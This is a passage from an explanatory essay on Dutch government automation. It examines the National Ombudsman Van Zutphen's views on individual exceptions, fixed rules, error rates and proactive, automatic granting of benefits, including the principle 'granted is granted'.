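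His complaint fits the advice on algorithms better. In 2018 the government published the Council of State's recommendations without responding to them individually, and promised to consider them as it carried out its digital plans. Seven years later, the Ministerie van BZK noted that the proposals it had just received for explaining algorithms were essentially the same as the Council's. The ministry's plans of June 2026 for risk selection include research, testing tools and ways to share knowledge, but no stop button for citizens.

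In the November 2025 reply, Rijkaart wrote that the human measure must lead, and named a bill to strengthen the General Administrative Law Act as one way to achieve this. The bill would change the duty to give reasons, but four months earlier the ministry had told the House that it would not use the bill to introduce a duty to explain algorithms.

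## Good rules, individual exceptions and automatic benefits

As Nationale ombudsman, Van Zutphen had written to the interior minister on 19 July 2024 with advice on a draft of that bill. He welcomed it but thought it put too much emphasis on individual exceptions (*maatwerk*). Officials owe everyone the human measure, including people with ordinary cases, whereas an exception is for someone whom the rules serve badly. The two are easy to confuse because both involve looking at the person. If many people need an exception, the rules themselves are probably at fault.

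### Why he distrusts exceptions

In his 2024 UWV interview with Wiegant, Van Zutphen complained that people misuse *maatwerk* to patch up bad policy. He had already made this complaint as Nationale ombudsman in his annual report for 2021, where he described how central government had handed tasks to municipalities without thinking them through, and often with less money. When municipalities then failed to help people properly, politicians tended to offer exceptions, which hid how unsound the policy had been from the start.

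In his 2024 letter, Van Zutphen made a more practical objection, that exceptions often don't reach the people who need them most. The draft bill spelled out that an agency may always depart from its own policy rule if the result would be disproportionate. To benefit, people have to know where to find the rule and how to interpret it, have a DigiD, and be able to argue their case before the agency or a judge. Van Zutphen also called exceptions an expensive promise, because they take up staff time and agencies were already short of staff. If government cannot keep this promise, people will trust it less.

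Van Zutphen would rather change the rule than make exceptions to it. His example was the SVB, which had adapted its policy rules to people's circumstances within the room the law already gave it, for instance by relaxing its rules on late applications for state pensions. Such a change also helps people who would never have asked for an exception.

Van Zutphen still sees a use for exceptions. UWV has special teams in which staff from different disciplines solve unusual cases and report structural problems to the ministry. He told Wiegant that he strongly supports these teams, provided they get the cases nobody else can solve and UWV learns from them.

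### Good results in 90 to 95 per cent of cases

In the same interview, Van Zutphen said government should design its processes, systems and rules to give a good result in 90 to 95 per cent of cases. He said officials should give a case extra attention and do something different only when these fail. He said he based this on a lot of research, but he did not name any of it or define a good result, so the figure is best read as a rough target.

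Even a scheme that meets this target leaves a lot of work. Suppose a scheme has one million users. At 95 per cent, 50,000 people still need something else, and at 90 per cent, 100,000 do. If one official could handle 500 of these cases a year, 50,000 cases would require 100 full-time officials.

The target is also weaker than it sounds for people who depend on several schemes. If someone uses five schemes that each work 95 per cent of the time, and failures are independent, the chance that all five work is about 77 per cent. In practice, failures probably cluster, because one wrong record can affect several schemes. Fewer people are then affected, but those who are have more problems on average. An agency that measures only its own scheme would miss how failures add up across schemes.

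The Dutch benefits system seems to fall well short of the target. About 2.3 million of the 8 million benefit awards made each year (29 per cent) turn out to be too high, according to *Ombudsvisie Proactieve overheid*, the Nationale ombudsman's May 2026 vision on proactive government. Some of the overpayments may be small, but having to pay money back is hardly a good result.

### The case for fixed rules

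Van Zutphen's target leaves most cases to ordinary rules, and there are good reasons for that. Van Eck, Bovens and Zouridis describe in *Algoritmische rechtstoepassing in de democratische rechtsstaat* how large Dutch agencies moved from officials who often knew applicants personally to computers that decide most cases alone. They think this did a lot of good, because citizens no longer depend on an official's prejudices or moods and can better predict the outcome. Automation also lets agencies handle huge numbers of cases. In 2014 computers made 77 per cent of the SVB's child benefit decisions. They also decided about 90 per cent of the 11 million tax returns filed each year.

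In her inaugural lecture as a professor of legislation, *Digitaal disciplineren anno 2026*, Lokin (2026) argued that agencies can no longer avoid automation, because there are too many detailed rules, and too many people to apply them to, for officials to do the work by hand. Drawing on earlier work by Zouridis, she said that automation can support legality, legal certainty and formal equality (people in the same situation get the same outcome). Governments had cut agencies' budgets since the early 1990s in the belief that digitalisation would save money, but she thinks it has not delivered the efficiency they promised.

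Van Zutphen accepts a good deal of this. After a symposium on 1 December 2025, he signed the note *Naar een realistische overheid* with the president of the Court of Audit and the vice-president of the Council of State (Algemene Rekenkamer, Nationale ombudsman en Raad van State). They use "realistic government" to mean one that makes promises it can keep and keeps them. They warned that relying too much on exceptions puts too much pressure on officials, can lead to arbitrary decisions, and can become unworkable at the scale of the benefits system. Defenders of fixed rules make much the same argument against discretion.

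But Van Zutphen does not think applying the same rules is enough to treat people equally. In its annual report for 2025, the Nationale ombudsman repeated that equal treatment also requires protection for everyone. The childcare benefits scandal supports his view, because the repayment rule was predictable and still ruinous.

Fixed rules do not remove discretion either. Van Eck and colleagues point out that much of it passes to the people who build the systems and decide how to turn the law into code. If a programmer misreads the law, the mistake can affect everyone rather than just the cases one official handles. Lokin gives the example of UWV, which for years made mistakes in disability benefits. The Court of Audit found that UWV had built some legal rules into its software incorrectly and had not updated one system when the law changed.

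Van Eck and colleagues therefore want a hardship clause in laws that computers carry out. This clause lets an agency depart from the rules when the result would be unreasonable. They also want a human decision-maker as a backup, and suggest making the ombudsman's recommendations binding where agencies automate their decisions, so that he would no longer have to rely on persuasion.

That is close to Van Zutphen's own position, but it leaves open who should get an exception. If officials can decide freely, articulate applicants may do better than others with the same problem, but strict criteria turn exceptions into one more set of rules. Agencies could reduce the problem by recording their exceptions and changing a rule when the same exception keeps coming up.

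The joint note also describes digital systems, including AI, as rigid by nature and less suited to weighing individual circumstances. This is true of fixed decision rules but less so of generative AI, which can take an applicant's whole letter into account. A better objection to letting generative AI decide is Lokin's argument that a decision should follow from rules based in law and from facts about the person, not from probabilities calculated from other people's data.

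### A duty to bring people what they are entitled to

In his speech to the House on 21 May 2026, Van Zutphen said government has a *brengplicht*, a duty to bring citizens what they can claim. According to the Tweede Kamer's transcript, he wanted government to inform and support people, and "perhaps even" grant benefits automatically if it knows who they are. He complained that agencies had been unable to combine their data and so did not know who should get social assistance.

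His office's vision, published with the annual report, is less hesitant. In it, the Nationale ombudsman argues that proactive government should be the norm, and the more proactive the better. Its main evidence is how many people miss out on benefits. The government's economic research bureau, the CPB, found that between 8 and 11.8 per cent of those entitled to housing benefit, healthcare benefit or the income-related child supplement did not receive it. That left more than €1 billion unclaimed in 2021 alone. The Labour Inspectorate put the figure for general social assistance at 37 per cent. Municipal schemes for people on low incomes reach on average only 30 to 50 per cent of those they are meant for.

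Almost everyone entitled to a state pension or child benefit gets it. Neither depends on income, and people most often fail to claim means-tested benefits. A review of 114 studies found several reasons, including not knowing about a scheme, shame, poor digital skills and not wanting to depend on the bureaucracy. People also fear having to pay money back, which is reasonable given that there are 2.3 million overpayments a year.

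The ombudsman wants government to grant benefits automatically wherever possible, above all those that place no obligations on the recipient. If a benefit comes with obligations, such as looking for work, the agency should offer people an application that it has filled in as far as it can. People should also be able to see their data and the calculations. Once government has granted a benefit, it should not reclaim the money, a principle the ombudsman calls "granted is granted" (*toegekend is toegekend*).

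He attaches conditions to this. The data must be accurate and up to date, and agencies must quickly correct any mistake everywhere it appears. They may use the data only to help people, not for enforcement. Citizens must be able to opt out and to change their minds later. He also notes that data protection is not an absolute right, and complains that agencies still too often use privacy law as a reason not to do the right thing.

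Smaller steps already seem to work. The Benefits Service and the health ministry sent personal letters to more than 200,000 people to tell them they might be entitled to healthcare benefit. Over 72,000 applied, though some might have done so anyway. DUO, the student finance agency, began ticking the box for a supplementary grant by default and then checking whether the student qualified. The application rate rose from 73 to 93 per cent in vocational education and from 69 to 90 per cent in higher education.

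Going further will be harder because agencies lack a clear legal basis for sharing data, and laws define the same terms differently. A bill before the House in May covered only UWV, the SVB and municipalities, leaving out the Tax Administration and DUO. It allowed municipalities to exchange data for this purpose but did not require them to. The cabinet had promised a plan to reform benefits, taxes and social security by the end of 2026.

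### Does this fit his warnings about automation?

Van Zutphen has spent years warning about automated government, and his office now wants computers to award benefits. One way to reconcile the two is to distinguish automation that gives people something from automation that accuses them or takes something away. A computer could then grant a benefit on its own, but a person would have to review the case before the government refused one.

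He has not stated this as a general principle, so it is an inference, but it fits much of what his office has written. The 2026 vision says the data must not be used for enforcement and that government should worry less about people claiming too much and more about people claiming too little. The distinction also fits the 2021 vision, in which human intervention matters more as the impact on citizens grows. Someone who wrongly gets a benefit usually suffers less than someone who wrongly loses one, as long as the government does not ask for the money back, so the argument depends on "granted is granted".

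But as the Nationale ombudsman himself points out, a higher benefit can end someone's right to other support and leave them worse off overall. A computer that granted the higher benefit automatically could therefore harm people even if it refused them nothing. Agencies would need to check the effect on a person's total support before paying.

If an agency grants a benefit automatically because its records understate someone's income, "granted is granted" means that the recipient keeps the money and the government bears the cost. That seems fair if the government made the mistake, and it gives agencies a reason to keep better records. The ombudsman cites Belgium as evidence that this can work, but he does not estimate the cost or say what should happen if someone lied. The principle would also be difficult to apply to benefits that depend on this year's income, which nobody knows for certain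 until the year is over.

The principle does not help someone who wrongly gets too little. Lokin describes a man whose housing benefit the Benefits Service set at zero because the population register listed someone else at his address. He did not know, because the main resident gets no notice when another person registers there. He has to ask his municipality to correct the register, and he has to prove that the other person does not live there, which is difficult. Even if he succeeds, the correction will not apply to the past.

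The ombudsman wants agencies to correct mistakes everywhere, but that would help this man only if they also repaired the consequences. This is hard to do in many systems. Van Eck and colleagues found that when an agency withdraws a decision, it sometimes cannot delete the resulting code and can only add a note that the code is wrong. If agencies automate more benefits before they fix this, they will also spread more mistakes.

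Lokin retells the case of Esther, whose travelling life did not fit the address format of the population register. She could no longer apply for a passport or take out insurance, although she still had to pay tax. A system that uses such records to grant benefits automatically could overlook someone like her. She might not find out, because no one would send her a refusal that she could dispute.

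Van Zutphen's answer here has little to do with computers. In his Salvation Army lecture, he described going out with the police in central Amsterdam at half past four on a Monday morning and finding people asleep everywhere. He said that officials find such people on the streets and in their neighbourhoods, not from behind a desk. He also praised Wageningen for replacing several schemes and their separate applications with one conversation and a budget. His office's vision keeps paper forms and physical counters.

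Officials can also use data to decide whom to talk to. In a pilot that the Nationale ombudsman cites, UWV offered a personal conversation to people on a disability benefit who had not paid their health insurance premiums for a long time. After six months without payment, a government agency takes over collection and charges a higher premium. In the first phase, in Rotterdam, this collection could stop in 43 per cent of cases. If automatic granting frees up staff, agencies could use them for more work like this, but they could also cut the jobs.

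To find people who are missing out on a benefit, an agency has to compare their circumstances with the rules. The same comparison can reveal people who receive too much. The ombudsman wants the law to forbid agencies from using the data for fraud control, and points to France, which has a general legal provision on sharing data for proactive services. A ban is probably necessary, because people who fear an investigation may opt out of the help. But parliament could repeal it, and would face pressure to do so after a large fraud case.

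The ban is also hard to reconcile with the demand to correct mistakes everywhere. If an agency discovers that someone earns more than it has on record, correcting the record may end a benefit, which will look a lot like enforcement to the person losing the money. Agencies could correct future payments and leave past ones alone, in keeping with "granted is granted". They would still need a separate rule for people who had deliberately deceived them.
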